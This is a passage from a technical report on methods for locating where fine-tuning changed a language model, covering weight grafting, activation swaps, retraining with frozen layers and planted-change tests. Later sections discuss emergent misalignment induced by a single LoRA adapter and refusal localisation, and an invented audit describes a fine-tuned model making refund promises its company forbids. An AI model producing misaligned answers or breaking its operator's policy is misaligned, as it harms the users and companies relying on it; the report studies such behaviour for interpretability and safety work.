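For RealSafe, the effects of grafting single blocks add up to more than the effect of grafting them together. For the Llama pair, the single-block effects add up to almost nothing, although grafting all the blocks together produces 21 refusals. This effect depends strongly on grafting blocks together, and testing only single blocks would have missed nearly all of it.

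Zong and colleagues also searched greedily, adding whichever block increased refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six combinations of model pair and benchmark, which they take as evidence that refusal is concentrated there. However, two of the six choices were ties, broken by a separate rule that counted other safe answers. In one, every block of the Llama pair had produced zero refusals, and in the other, five RealSafe blocks had each produced three. Results from larger grafts don't fit the claim very well either. On the 100 prompts, the second half of RealSafe's layers produced 44 refusals and the first half, which includes layers 8 to 11, produced 24, so the best single block is evidently a poor guide to which half produces more refusals.

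Adding a block sometimes reduced the number of refusals. On the 100 prompts, the greedy search reached 64 refusals with six blocks and 61 with all seven. That drop is too small to mean much, especially since the search keeps the highest of several noisy results at each step. But on 30 TwinPrompt prompts the number fell from 24 to 19, and it fell at least once in five of the six searches, so changes in one block can probably weaken the effect of changes in others.

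### Where weights changed and where they matter

A large change in a block's weights does not always have a large effect. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* measures weight change and also swaps blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models. The weights changed most in the late layers, where a probe also predicted the next token best. But in OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first 20 per cent of the layers lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by only 0.001, and replacing the last 20 per cent lowered it by 0.002. Replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003.

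The paper takes this as evidence that new knowledge ends up in the middle layers. A difference of 0.003 is three questions in a thousand, which could easily be noise, although the same pattern appeared in other models and tests. The two checkpoints may hardly differ on this test, which would leave almost no gap for any swap to recover.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, studied a clearer difference. They used reinforcement learning to train two 64-layer models to write programs, starting from the same checkpoint. One model was rewarded if its programs passed small tests, while the other's programs had to pass large tests too. On hard problems, the first model wrote more programs that were too slow, and the second wrote more that gave wrong answers. Both solved about the same number of problems. The method is the same even though neither model was trained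 from the other.

The difference between the two checkpoints' weights was spread almost evenly over layers 2 to 63. Zheng and colleagues then combined the two models, taking the layers below a cut from one and the rest from the other. Swapping the first or last 16 layers changed the number of timeouts by fewer than 6, while swapping layers 16 to 47 reproduced the full shift or slightly more. Swapping layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the network, reproduced about half of it.

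This is good evidence that equal amounts of weight change can have very unequal effects. The hybrids still solved between 32.8 and 37.4 per cent of the problems, so a breakdown of the network doesn't explain the shift in timeouts. The result for layers 24 to 31 is less complete, because Zheng and colleagues didn't swap any other block of eight layers by itself. Another eight layers within the middle half might have as large an effect.

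Stitching at a single cut is essentially the same as copying the complete state there, so its results can also depend on the direction of the swap. Weight swaps provide new information when they exchange a block in the middle, which requires two cuts.

### Choosing a block by its activations

The size of the weight change is a poor guide to which block to graft, so an investigator might use the activations to choose instead. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* for six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set contained a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model trained to reason.

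They took activations from 11 places in every layer and calculated CKA between every pair of places within a model. A method from brain research then gave each place one coordinate, so that places with similar patterns of similarity ended up close together. Brain researchers call this axis a gradient, which has nothing to do with the gradients used in training. After aligning the reasoning model's coordinates with the base's, they measured how far each layer had moved:

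displacement = | coordinate in the reasoning model − coordinate in the base |

For comparison, they measured the relative weight change of each layer, ‖θ(trained) − θ(base)‖ / ‖θ(base)‖, where θ contains all of the layer's weights. The two measures were almost uncorrelated, with a median rank correlation across layers of −0.014 over twelve comparisons.

In each set, the researchers selected the span of layers, 15 to 35 per cent of the total, with the largest displacement on 87 mathematics problems. They copied its weights from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned one. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on those problems and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. Copying equally wide spans that did not overlap the selected one lowered accuracy on average. Copying the selected span gave higher accuracy than copying an equally wide span around the peak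 in weight change in all 18 combinations of model and test.

Those controls make it unlikely that just any graft from a reasoning model would have helped. But the gains were small, and several of the comparisons with other positions have intervals that include zero. The host was also the instruction-tuned model, not the base, so each graft replaced changes that instruction tuning had made. The experiment therefore shows which reasoning weights work well in another model, which is slightly different from showing which changes separate the reasoning model from its base. A further experiment, on OLMo 3 7B, used the real base as the host. Grafting in layers 8 to 14 from the checkpoint at the end of its supervised reasoning training raised accuracy on the 87 problems by 8.0 points.

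The most informative result is an exchange in both directions between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and UltraMedical, a medical model trained from it. Lee and colleagues again chose the span by displacement, this time layers 13 to 18, and tested the models on 1,273 medical questions:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned parent | 63.2% |
| Parent with the medical model's layers 13–18 | 69.6% |
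| Medical model | 73.0% |
| Medical model with the parent's layers 13–18 | 73.8% |

The graft reproduced 66 per cent of the gap. The restoration removed none of it, since accuracy rose by 0.9 points (interval −1.3 to 3.0). The last row is also the parent with every medical weight except those in layers 13 to 18, so the other layers are sufficient to produce the gap without them. The two sets of layers are therefore redundant, with an interaction of −7.3 percentage points. Resetting layers 13 to 18 would not remove the effect of the medical training, even though those layers can produce most of it.

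### Weight Patching

A search over single neurons tests far more parts than a search over blocks, and open-ended answers make each test hard to score. Sun and colleagues developed Weight Patching for searches with both difficulties. They studied pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models on simple instructions, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas.

Instead of scoring the answers, they first construct an internal direction, the anchor. For each prompt, they run the instruction-tuned model with and without the instruction and subtract one state from the other at a fixed position:

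v = average of [h(with instruction) − h(without instruction)]

They do this at several layers and keep the layer where adding v to the base's state does most to make the base follow the instruction. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding v worked best in the middle and later layers. A model's score F is the similarity between v and the model's state at the chosen layer, and the gap is G = F(descendant) − F(base).

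Every component c, a head or a neuron, gets two scores. The weight score is

E_w(c) = average of [F(base with c's weights from the descendant) − F(base)] / G

and the activation score is

E_a(c) = average of [F(base with c's activation from the descendant) − F(base)] / G

Both scores are recoveries with the anchor as the outcome. The copied activation includes the effects of all changes in earlier layers, whereas the copied weights act on the base's own input. A component with a high activation score and a low weight score probably passes on a difference that began elsewhere. Both scores divide by the gap separately for each prompt, so they are sensitive to small gaps.

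#### A faster approximation

Testing every neuron exactly in the 13-billion-parameter model took 20 days on three graphics cards. Sun and colleagues therefore also estimate the weight score from the gradient of F in the base:

F(base with c's weights from the descendant) − F(base) ≈ sum of Δθ × ∂F/∂θ over the weights of c

where Δθ is how much training changed a weight and ∂F/∂θ is how fast F changes with it. This takes 28 seconds for all the neurons. The 20 heads with the highest estimates included about two thirds of the exact top 20. For the top 1,000 neurons the overlap was 80 per cent in the smallest model but only 49 per cent in the largest.

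The approximation assumes that F changes linearly with the weights. In network A, the base's u is 0 and layer 3 responds only above 0.1, so a tiny change in layer 1 doesn't affect the output and the gradient is zero. The estimate for layer 1 would be 0, although grafting that layer reproduces the whole deviation. The approximation is still useful for shortlisting components for exact tests, but a low estimate is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

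#### From shallow neurons to later execution

On the capital-letters task, the highest activation scores were in middle-layer heads and nearby neurons, while the highest weight scores were mostly in early-layer neurons. Knocking out a few of the highest-scoring heads badly damaged the behaviour, but putting those heads into the base recovered little of it. The early-layer neurons had strong effects in both tests, as did neurons after the anchor layer.

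Sun and colleagues infer that the behaviour starts in changed neurons in shallow layers, middle-layer heads then collect and route the signal, and later neurons turn it into text. These heads also attended more to the words of the instruction than random heads or the same heads in the base model did. Across the six tasks, heads and neurons kept these roles, although each task used partly different components.

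The evidence that the heads only route the signal is incomplete. In network B, layer 3 has an activation score of 1 and a weight score of 0, the same scores as a component that only passes a signal on. But its changed weights are half of the origin. The middle-layer heads could likewise have changed in a way that works only with new shallow neurons. Restoring the base weights of only these heads in the instruction-tuned model would help settle this. If the behaviour survived, the changes in the heads would not be necessary for it.

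The researchers also traced which neurons supply the heads. On average, about 35 per cent of the neurons traced from a head also had high weight scores. This overlap is partly a result of the method, because the tracing combines the same weight changes with gradients that lead to the same anchor.

Neurons also interact. Knocking out a small set of shallow neurons made the behaviour collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for it. The scores of single neurons may therefore be of little use for judging how much the set contributes.

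#### Is the anchor the right outcome?

An internal anchor summarises behaviour over a whole answer in one number, which makes thousands of tests feasible. But only six of the benchmark's tasks gave a direction strong enough to use, so the findings apply only to instructions that a single direction represents well.

The anchor also comes from the instruction-tuned model, so a graft that made the base model follow the instruction by a different mechanism would get a low score. A graft could also turn the state towards v without making the model follow the instruction.

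The choice of anchor layer is just as important. Components after that layer cannot affect the state there, so their weight score is zero by definition. For these components, Sun and colleagues instead measure how far the next-token distribution diverges from the instruction-tuned model's. Shallow and middle layers can be compared directly because they share one measure, but the later stage is separate partly because the method uses a different measure for it.

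Sun and colleagues check sets of components against the benchmark's own scoring of the answers, which makes the anchor much more credible. We would use an anchor to select candidates and then always test them on behaviour against random sets of equal size.

### Grafting at chosen token positions

An ordinary graft applies to the whole text, so it doesn't show at which words the changed weights matter. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, solve this by switching weights while the model reads:

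weights of component c at position t = base if γ(c, t) = 0, descendant if γ(c, t) = 1

The investigator sets γ for every component and position. Nief and colleagues object that activation patching overwrites the information already in a state. Their method keeps that state and changes only the computation applied to it.

They trained four models, including Gemma and GPT-2 XL, on invented facts about which actors appear together in which films. The test sentence names one actor and stops just before the other. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the five most probable next tokens.

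In the simplest version, all the weights at a position come from one checkpoint. The keys and values computed there stay in place, and later positions can read them even if they use the other checkpoint's weights. (Exchanging the whole cache, as Loos and Eberle did, is the special case in which all earlier positions use the same checkpoint.)

The models produced the new facts by two routes. In the first, which Nief and colleagues call enrichment, the descendant's weights can add the fact to the state at the first actor's name, and the base's weights can then pass it on. In the second, which they call recall, the descendant's weights at the last position can retrieve the fact from a name that the base has processed. For some models and sentences, one route was enough. Using both nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model.

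To test whether the first name and the last position were necessary, Nief and colleagues kept the base weights there and used descendant weights everywhere else. Accuracy fell to almost zero in all four models, so the descendant weights elsewhere were not enough. When only the last position kept its base weights, accuracy was also near zero in three models but much higher in GPT-2 XL. The last position is therefore necessary in some models, while GPT-2 XL can partly do without it. Accepting any of five tokens raises the scores, but they report the same pattern for other cut-offs.

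They also separated learning the facts from learning the task by fine-tuning a control model on sentences of the same form without the tested facts. The control model's attention weights could support the recall route, but the feed-forward weights in the final layers had to come from a model that had learned the facts. Without this control, the attention changes could have been mistaken for part of where the model stores the facts.

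### Hybrids that do not fit together

As in the four-cell test, a hybrid combines layers that were not trained together. When Lee and colleagues put the last eight layers of a reasoning model into the medical model, medical accuracy dropped sharply and the answers often became repetitive. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* suggests that swaps at the edges of the network do worse because late layers depend more on neighbouring layers.

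A mismatch can produce both kinds of error. If restoring a block makes the descendant incoherent, it loses almost every skill, and the block looks necessary whether or not its changes caused the deviation. If a graft makes the base incoherent, the block looks insufficient even if it contains the relevant changes. Equal-size grafts elsewhere only partly solve this, because foreign weights disrupt some positions more than others.

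One can check directly whether a swap has damaged the hybrid by measuring something that should not change, such as how well it predicts ordinary text. Counting failures by type also helps. Zheng and colleagues could trust their stitched models because timeouts and wrong answers changed in opposite directions while the share of solved problems stayed about the same. Lee and colleagues found that hybrids with grafts at the selected spans still solved 92 per cent of previously solved problems, compared with 82 per cent for grafts elsewhere, so part of the selected spans' advantage was that they did less damage.

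One can also graft a block gradually:

θ(α) = θ(base) + α × (θ(descendant) − θ(base))

with α rising from 0 to 1 for that block only. Zheng and colleagues did this for whole models and found that behaviour changed smoothly between the two checkpoints. For a single block, a smooth change in the score with steady performance on ordinary text suggests that the parts are compatible. If both collapse at the same α, the score says little about the deviation, and the investigator should record that hybrid as a missing result instead of a recovery of zero.

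## Retraining with chosen layers fixed

A hybrid of two checkpoints can fail because its layers never trained together. To avoid this problem, the investigator can go back to the base, repeat the fine-tuning with some layers held fixed, and check whether the deviation appears. The other layers can adapt to the restriction, so the result is a coherent network. Unlike swaps, retraining can also show whether training could have produced the deviation without changing the fixed layers.

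### Freezing a block or training only one

Freezing layers 9 to 16 and training the rest tests whether the deviation can develop without changes to that block. Training only layers 9 to 16 tests whether it can develop through changes to those layers alone. Each restricted run needs the same data, data order and number of steps as an unrestricted run. The comparison should cover training loss as well as the deviation, because a model that has learned little overall won't show the deviation, whichever layers were frozen. Freezing a block of equal size elsewhere provides a control.

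The outcome of freezing a block can differ from the outcome of restoring it in the finished descendant:

| Block restored after training | Block frozen during training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation disappears | Deviation doesn't develop | Training needs this block to produce the deviation |
| Deviation disappears | Deviation develops | The original run used the block, but training can take another route |
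| Deviation remains | Deviation develops | The deviation doesn't need the block |
| Deviation remains | Deviation doesn't develop | The block helped only during training, or freezing it made training worse in general |

Retraining therefore shows where a network can learn a deviation, which may not be where it learned it in the original run. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, faced this limit when looking for the layers in which language models memorise wrong answers. They fine-tuned 12-layer models on classification tasks after giving 15 per cent of the training examples a wrong label. They then reset some layers to their original weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layers on correctly labelled examples only. If the model still gave the memorised wrong labels, it didn't need the reset layers to store them. If it gave the correct labels,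 the result was ambiguous, because retraining can end in several solutions and only some preserve the memorised labels.

Training only one block can be misleading in the same way. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, trained progressively more layers, starting from the output end, and recorded how many were needed to come within 5 per cent of the loss from full fine-tuning. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows another, training only the top layer of BERT-base was enough. But when Billa fine-tuned all the layers on this task, the states changed a lot well below the top layer: at 60 per cent of the depth, the Procrustes distance from the base was 0.54, about half its value at the last layer.

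The example is weaker than it looks, though, because the top layer may have learned little except to correct a strong initial bias. At the start, BERT answered "yes" for 88 per cent of inputs, when "yes" was correct for only half. In a related experiment of the same length, the loss ended between 0.689 and 0.694, and pure guessing gives 0.693.

Choosing the block from an analysis of the base can also go wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and repeatedly measured which components mattered for the task. The important components changed during training, especially in attention, even for a task the model could already do well. An investigator who trains only the components that matter in the base may therefore freeze ones that would have become important during unrestricted training. A failed restricted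 run is thus weak evidence about where an unrestricted run would have learned the deviation.

The activations of frozen layers can still change. In one of Billa's settings, the lower half of BERT-base was frozen, yet the states at 40 per cent of the depth moved by 0.09, presumably because the embedding table was still changing and altered the input to the frozen layers. Keeping the states below a block identical requires freezing the embeddings too.

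### Why late layers usually change most

Many fine-tuning recipes train only the late layers, or train them faster than the others, on the assumption that they need to change most. Billa tested how generally this holds in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but some were Mamba and RWKV models, which use a running memory instead of attention.

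For each run, Billa fed 290 fixed inputs to the model before and after training, averaged the states over token positions, and compared them at seven depths by Procrustes distance and CKA. A straight line fitted to the seven values gives

change at relative depth d ≈ slope × d + constant

and a positive slope means that change tends to increase towards the output. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs, which included uniform learning rates, LoRA and partly frozen networks. The exception was a code model whose slope was −0.03. Separate runs on larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also gave positive slopes throughout.

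The slope can be positive even when some layers change less than the one before. When Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, a method that teaches a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence, the distance rose from 0.13 near the input to 1.18 at 40 per cent of the depth, then fell to 0.57 at the last layer. The slope was still 0.42. Finding an onset or a peak requires the seven values, not just the slope.

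The steepness depended partly on the training objective. Billa measured how much each new objective differed from the model's original one by comparing, before fine-tuning, the gradients that the two produced at the last layer. In 8 of 9 models, the slope tended to be steeper when the objectives differed more. How far the change spread depended more on the model. By CKA, the last layer accounted for 98 to 100 per cent of the measured change in GPT-2 and OPT, but for about half in Pythia and CodeGen. Part of a large change at the last layer can come from the measurement, because in many models the last state in HuggingFace's list has already gone through the final normalisation.

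### Equalising the updates

Late layers may change most because the task requires it, or because training gives them larger updates. They are closer to the loss, and the training signal can weaken before it reaches the early layers. Billa's standard setting widened this difference by lowering the learning rate by 5 per cent per layer towards the input, but late layers also changed most with a uniform rate.

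To separate these explanations, Billa repeated some of the training with an equal-step control. After each step of the optimiser, AdamW, the control rescales the update of every layer:

new weights = W + τ × (‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) × ΔW

Here W is the layer's weights before the step, ΔW is the update that AdamW made, and τ is 0.001. Each step then changes every layer's weights by 0.1 per cent of their norm. The control keeps the direction of the update and changes only its size. If late layers changed more only because their updates were larger, the slope should disappear.

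Billa applied the control to five transformers with two kinds of layer. In a sequential block, the feed-forward network receives the output of attention. In a parallel block, both read the same state and the model adds their outputs. The table gives the slope under standard training, then with equal steps. Barlow Twins, like SimCSE, trains the vectors for whole sentences.

| Model | Block | Usual language task | Filling in spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
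|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

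The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks and, by Billa's count, in 2 of 8 with parallel blocks. Billa leaves Pythia's slope of 0.02 for filling in spans out of the parallel-block count but includes it in another. In that other count, 7 of 8 slopes stayed positive for the two language tasks in the four models other than BERT.

The difference between block types doesn't seem to be fixed. On the usual language task, the slope with equal steps was 0.10 in OPT-1.3B and 0.27 in Pythia-1.4B. Because both are positive, Billa describes the difference as narrowing with scale. The difference also changed direction, from 0.30 in favour of the sequential model at the smaller size to 0.17 in favour of the parallel model at the larger size. These results are enough to reject a simple rule about block types, but one model of each type and one objective at the larger size are too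 few to establish another rule.

Billa concludes that the late concentration of change has several causes, including the size of the updates. This seems right, and the values at each depth suggest that update size matters even in some cases where the slope persisted. On BERT's usual task, the slope barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.24. But the last layer's states changed 5 times as much as those near the input under standard training, and only 1.8 times as much with equal steps. The slope doesn't reflect this drop in the ratio because the control made the change larger at every depth.

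The slope can be zero even when the layers changed by different amounts. With equal steps, Pythia's change on the usual task was 0.37 near the input, 0.96 at 40 per cent of the depth and 0.48 at the end, which happens to give a flat line.

The control can also create early change that ordinary training wouldn't produce. Billa suggests that SimCSE and Barlow Twins give the early layers of these text-generating models almost no gradient. The control enlarges the tiny updates to these layers until they are as big as the updates to other layers, although their direction is mostly noise. A slope that disappears under these conditions is poor evidence that the late change in the original run was an artefact.

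A slope that remains when the layers take equal steps also doesn't show that the late layers have a special role. The state at each layer still includes differences passed up from the layers below, so the slope can be positive even if every layer learns equally.

For a particular deviation, control fine-tunes are usually the better comparison because they receive updates of similar sizes and accumulate differences in the same way. Equal-step training can instead test whether the deviation still develops when late layers don't receive larger updates. This requires measuring the retrained model's behaviour as well as its states, which Billa's study did not set out to do.

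### Planting a change in a known layer

Investigators rarely know the true origin of a deviation, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. But they can create a descendant with a known origin by training the new behaviour into only certain weights. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that treating another method's answer as the truth would only test whether the two methods agree.

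The simplest version trains one layer, say layer 20 of 32, and freezes everything else. The methods should then give these results:

- Exact comparison finds no difference before layer 20 and a difference right after it.
- A logit lens or a probe may detect the deviation only several layers later, which shows how late the onset is with that readout.
- Copying the descendant's complete state into the base gives a recovery of 0 up to layer 19 and 1 from layer 20 onwards. Copying the output of a single later component can also give a positive recovery, although its weights never changed.
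- Grafting layer 20 gives a recovery of 1, and grafting any other layer gives 0.

Retraining a network with some layers fixed is a good check of the code, but too easy a test of weight swaps. The fixed layers are identical in both checkpoints, so swapping them can't have any effect. A harder test changes all the layers but allows only a few to learn the behaviour under study.

Dankers and Titov built such a test by training each model on two tasks at once. The first task, judging whether one text implies another, updated every layer. The second task had some wrong labels and could update only two layers: 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12. Dankers and Titov then used four methods to try to find those two layers, for nine different second tasks.

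Swapping layers with a model trained on the correct labels, in effect a control fine-tune, found the right two layers almost every time, as did resetting and retraining layers. The other two methods ranked one of these layers first in just over 60 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing. One of these methods ranked layers by the size of the gradient for forgetting the wrong labels, and in Pythia it was barely better than guessing. The other trained a probe at each layer to tell wrongly labelled examples from the rest, and chose the layer where the probe's score increased most.

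This is good evidence that weight swaps can find the origin even when training has also changed other layers. Dankers and Titov caution that the test favours swapping and retraining because it confines the wrong labels to whole layers, the same units these methods work on. When they let the wrong labels update every layer, replacing a single layer usually corrected fewer than 15 per cent of the memorised answers. In the two cases they examined closely, they had to replace 7 to 10 of the 12 layers to correct all of them. A method that finds two planted layers may therefore help less with ordinary fine-tuning, where the origin can span most of the network.

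Other tests plant information in much smaller parts of a network. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) injected new information into a small set of weights and checked whether methods for finding important neurons could locate those weights. According to the published version of the paper (2024), all five methods succeeded to some extent, and those adapted from network pruning did well. Even the successful methods selected neurons that the model also used for other memorised text.

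Boglioni and colleagues taught models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then tried to delete the details of half the groups with current unlearning methods. The models mostly stopped giving those details, but the methods had changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers restricted a simple gradient method to the weights those groups' data had updated, it erased the details much more reliably.

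Suppressing a behaviour is thus poor evidence that an edit found its origin. But these weights were scattered over most of the network, so the experiment doesn't test whether a method can find a layer. Sun and colleagues make the related point that the origin Weight Patching finds depends on the size of the parts it exchanges, which in their case are heads and neurons.

No one seems to have tested the onset rules and activation swaps described in this report in this way yet. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues planted a signal in artificial states rather than in a network's weights, so they tested when a rule detects a signal but not whether the onset is near the layer that learned it. Dankers and Titov's probe method used the largest increase rather than a persistence rule, and they didn't swap activations. Zhou's experiment with invented codes controlled the prompts but not which layers could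 learn from them. Haseeb and Tahir replaced attention heads in models that had no planted origin to compare with.

### Models changed by a single adapter

Models with emergent misalignment could help fill this gap. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced this behaviour in a language model with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible kind. For a frozen weight matrix W, such an adapter gives

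W′ = W + s·b·aᵀ

where a and b are the two vectors that training adjusts and s is a fixed scale. For an input x, the output of the matrix changes by s(a·x)b. The adapter thus measures how far the input points along a and adds a corresponding amount of b. All other weights stay the same, so this one matrix is the causal origin of every difference between the two checkpoints, even if the harmful answers become visible only much later in the network.

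Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that different fine-tunes with emergent misalignment represent it along similar directions. The layer where such a direction is easiest to read, or where removing it works best, may not be where the misalignment originates. With a single adapter, an investigator can check this by comparing that layer with the one that training changed.

Such a test is worthwhile only if the deviation is reproducible, which needs checking. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used Turner and colleagues' setup to fine-tune Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They measured misalignment with 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. The risky advice made the model misaligned, and about 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to reverse this. After the complete round of safe advice, the model stayed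 aligned even through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

They also looked for the sudden change of direction in the adapter's vectors that Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment. A spike appeared around step 200 of the first round but not in later rounds, and misalignment didn't rise at the same time. The mismatch in timing is uncertain because they seem to have compared the spike in the single-adapter model with misalignment scores from a model that had larger adapters throughout.

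A useful planted test would therefore start with several single-adapter models trained with different seeds, and with controls trained on safe answers of the same length. It would then add harmless fine-tuning of all the other layers, so that weight swaps could also identify the wrong layer.

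## Matching the claim to the evidence

A deviation may be visible in a block of layers, carried by the block's activations, produced by its changed weights, or of a kind that training can produce only in that block. It is easy to describe the result of one experiment in words that only a different experiment would justify.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Wording the evidence permits | Finding that would overturn it |
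|---|---|---|---|
| Visible by layer l | An onset from a readout and rule chosen in advance, with a measured error rate and an interval | "With this probe and these prompts, the checkpoints differ detectably from layer l" | Control fine-tunes cross the threshold just as early, or the onset moves on new prompts |
| Carried at l | Activation swaps in both directions, with a self-patch and a control state | "Swapping the state at l reproduces X per cent of the deviation and removes Y per cent" | A control fine-tune's state has the same effect |
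| Produced by changed weights in block S | Grafting and restoration of S, compared with other blocks of equal size and with a control fine-tune | "The changes in S alone reproduce X per cent, and undoing them removes Y per cent" | Other blocks do as much, or the hybrid has simply broken down |
| Learnable only in S | Retraining with S frozen, with only S trained, and with other blocks frozen, over several seeds | "With this data and these settings, the deviation did not develop while S was frozen" | One run with S frozen develops the deviation |

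A claim in the table can be true even if the ones above it are false. For example, weight swaps may show that layers 6 to 9 produce a deviation that no readout detects before layer 18. The last claim is the hardest to establish because it contains the word "only". No matter how many runs fail with S frozen, a longer run or a different learning rate might succeed.

### An invented audit

The following case is invented. A company trains a 32-layer model further on its customer-service chats. Before this training, the model promised refunds that company policy forbids in 4 per cent of its answers to 500 test prompts. Now it does so in 40 per cent. A probe that recognises a coming promise puts the onset at layer 18, with an interval from 16 to 20. The company's engineers then exchange weights between the two checkpoints and divide each change by the gap of 36 percentage points:

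| Hybrid | Forbidden promises | Calculation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendant with the base's layers 17–19 | 37% | (40 − 37) / 36 | 8% removed |
| Descendant with the base's layers 6–9 | 10% | (40 − 10) / 36 | 83% removed |
| Base with the descendant's layers 6–9 | 22% | (22 − 4) / 36 | 50% reproduced |
| Descendant with random blocks of equal size from the base | about 38% | (40 − 38) / 36 | 6% removed |

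With 500 prompts, a rate near 40 per cent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the engineers can't distinguish the effect of restoring layers 17 to 19 from that of restoring random layers. If they had trusted the onset and reset only those layers, the company would still have a model that makes forbidden promises in 37 per cent of its answers.

The changes in layers 6 to 9 clearly matter, but they don't account for the whole difference. By themselves, they add 18 points to the base's 4 per cent. Restoring layers 6 to 9 leaves only the other changes, which add 6 points. Together, the two sets of changes add 36 points, so 12 of those points seem to need both.

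Those 12 points may be a product of the scale. In log odds (the logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate), the changes to layers 6 to 9 add 1.91 on their own and the other changes add 0.98. These sum to 2.89, close to the 2.77 that both sets add when combined. There is almost no interaction on this scale, so the engineers shouldn't report that the two sets of changes depend on each other.

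They could justifiably write:

> On these prompts, restoring the base's weights in layers 6 to 9 removed 83 per cent of the increase in forbidden promises, compared with about 6 per cent for random blocks of equal size. Grafting the changed versions of those layers into the base reproduced half of the increase. The changed weights in layers 6 to 9 are a major part of the causal origin, and changes elsewhere also contribute. Our probe detects the difference from layer 18 onward (interval 16 to 20), but restoring layers 17 to 19 had no more effect than restoring random layers.

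The engineers still can't say that layers 17 to 19 play no part, because another block might make up for their loss. They also can't say that freezing layers 6 to 9 would have prevented the problem, since they didn't retrain the model.

The audit lacks some checks that could weaken even this conclusion. If the model with restored layers 6 to 9 writes gibberish, it will make few promises for that reason alone. Damage is a less likely explanation for the graft result, because damaging the base is unlikely to make it promise refunds. But the audit didn't compare the graft with random grafts, or include a control fine-tune to test whether any training on customer chats would have had the same effect. And if the engineers chose layers 6 to 9 because they were the best of many blocks, they need to repeat the swaps on new prompts.

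### A real case with mixed results

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) applied a similar set of tests to real checkpoints. It tested whether 19 language models could correct a text after a program reported its exact error, for example that it was ten words too long. Each model could revise the text up to eight times. With the same plain prompt format, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct succeeded in 48 per cent of the tasks that required an exact word count, while its base model succeeded in 0.6 per cent.

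In an appendix, the researchers looked for the changes behind such differences in three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, giving both checkpoints in each pair the same tokens. They used probes to test whether the state at the end of the prompt contained the direction of the error (too long or too short) and its size (2 words or 10). Because they chose the last layer for the probes in advance, the probe result doesn't identify an onset. They also swapped activations, restored base weights and grafted instruction-tuned weights. Layers in the table are numbered from 0.

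| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for error direction, base and tuned | 90% and 88% | 81% and 88% | 94% and 92% |
| Base weights restored in the tuned model | Success fell for layers 8–15 and for the output part | Success fell by 6.5 points (layers 0–8) and 5.2 points (9–17) | Success fell by 29.8 points (layers 21–30) and 22.9 points (31–41) |
| Activations swapped | Tuned states improved the base's direction but worsened the size of its edits | Failed the researchers' criteria | Failed the researchers' criteria |
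| Tuned weights grafted into the base | Direction improved, but few tasks succeeded | Edits increased the error more often | Layers 21–30 improved direction and brought a few successes |

The probes would have predicted the behaviour poorly. The last layer of the Llama base contains the direction of the error at least as clearly as the last layer of the tuned model, yet the base edited in the right direction only 25 per cent of the time on a set of 96 test prompts. In Llama, the probe for the size of the error was more accurate on the tuned model (85 per cent) than on the base (63 per cent). It showed no difference in Qwen, and in Gemma it was slightly more accurate on the base.

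Restoration gave the most consistent results, lowering success in all three pairs. The researchers confirmed the effect in Llama on 360 cases that they hadn't used to choose the layers. But almost any damage to a network can make it worse at a skill such as revision. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that broad disruption makes it harder to assign functions to layers. In Gemma, restoring layers 31 to 41 left the final texts an average of 119 words further from the required length, which looks more like general damage than the loss of one ability.

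Some evidence points against a uniform breakdown, though. Gemma returned to an earlier draft 23 percentage points more often after layers 21 to 30 were restored, but 38.5 points less often after layers 31 to 41 were restored. The two groups of layers apparently affect revision differently.

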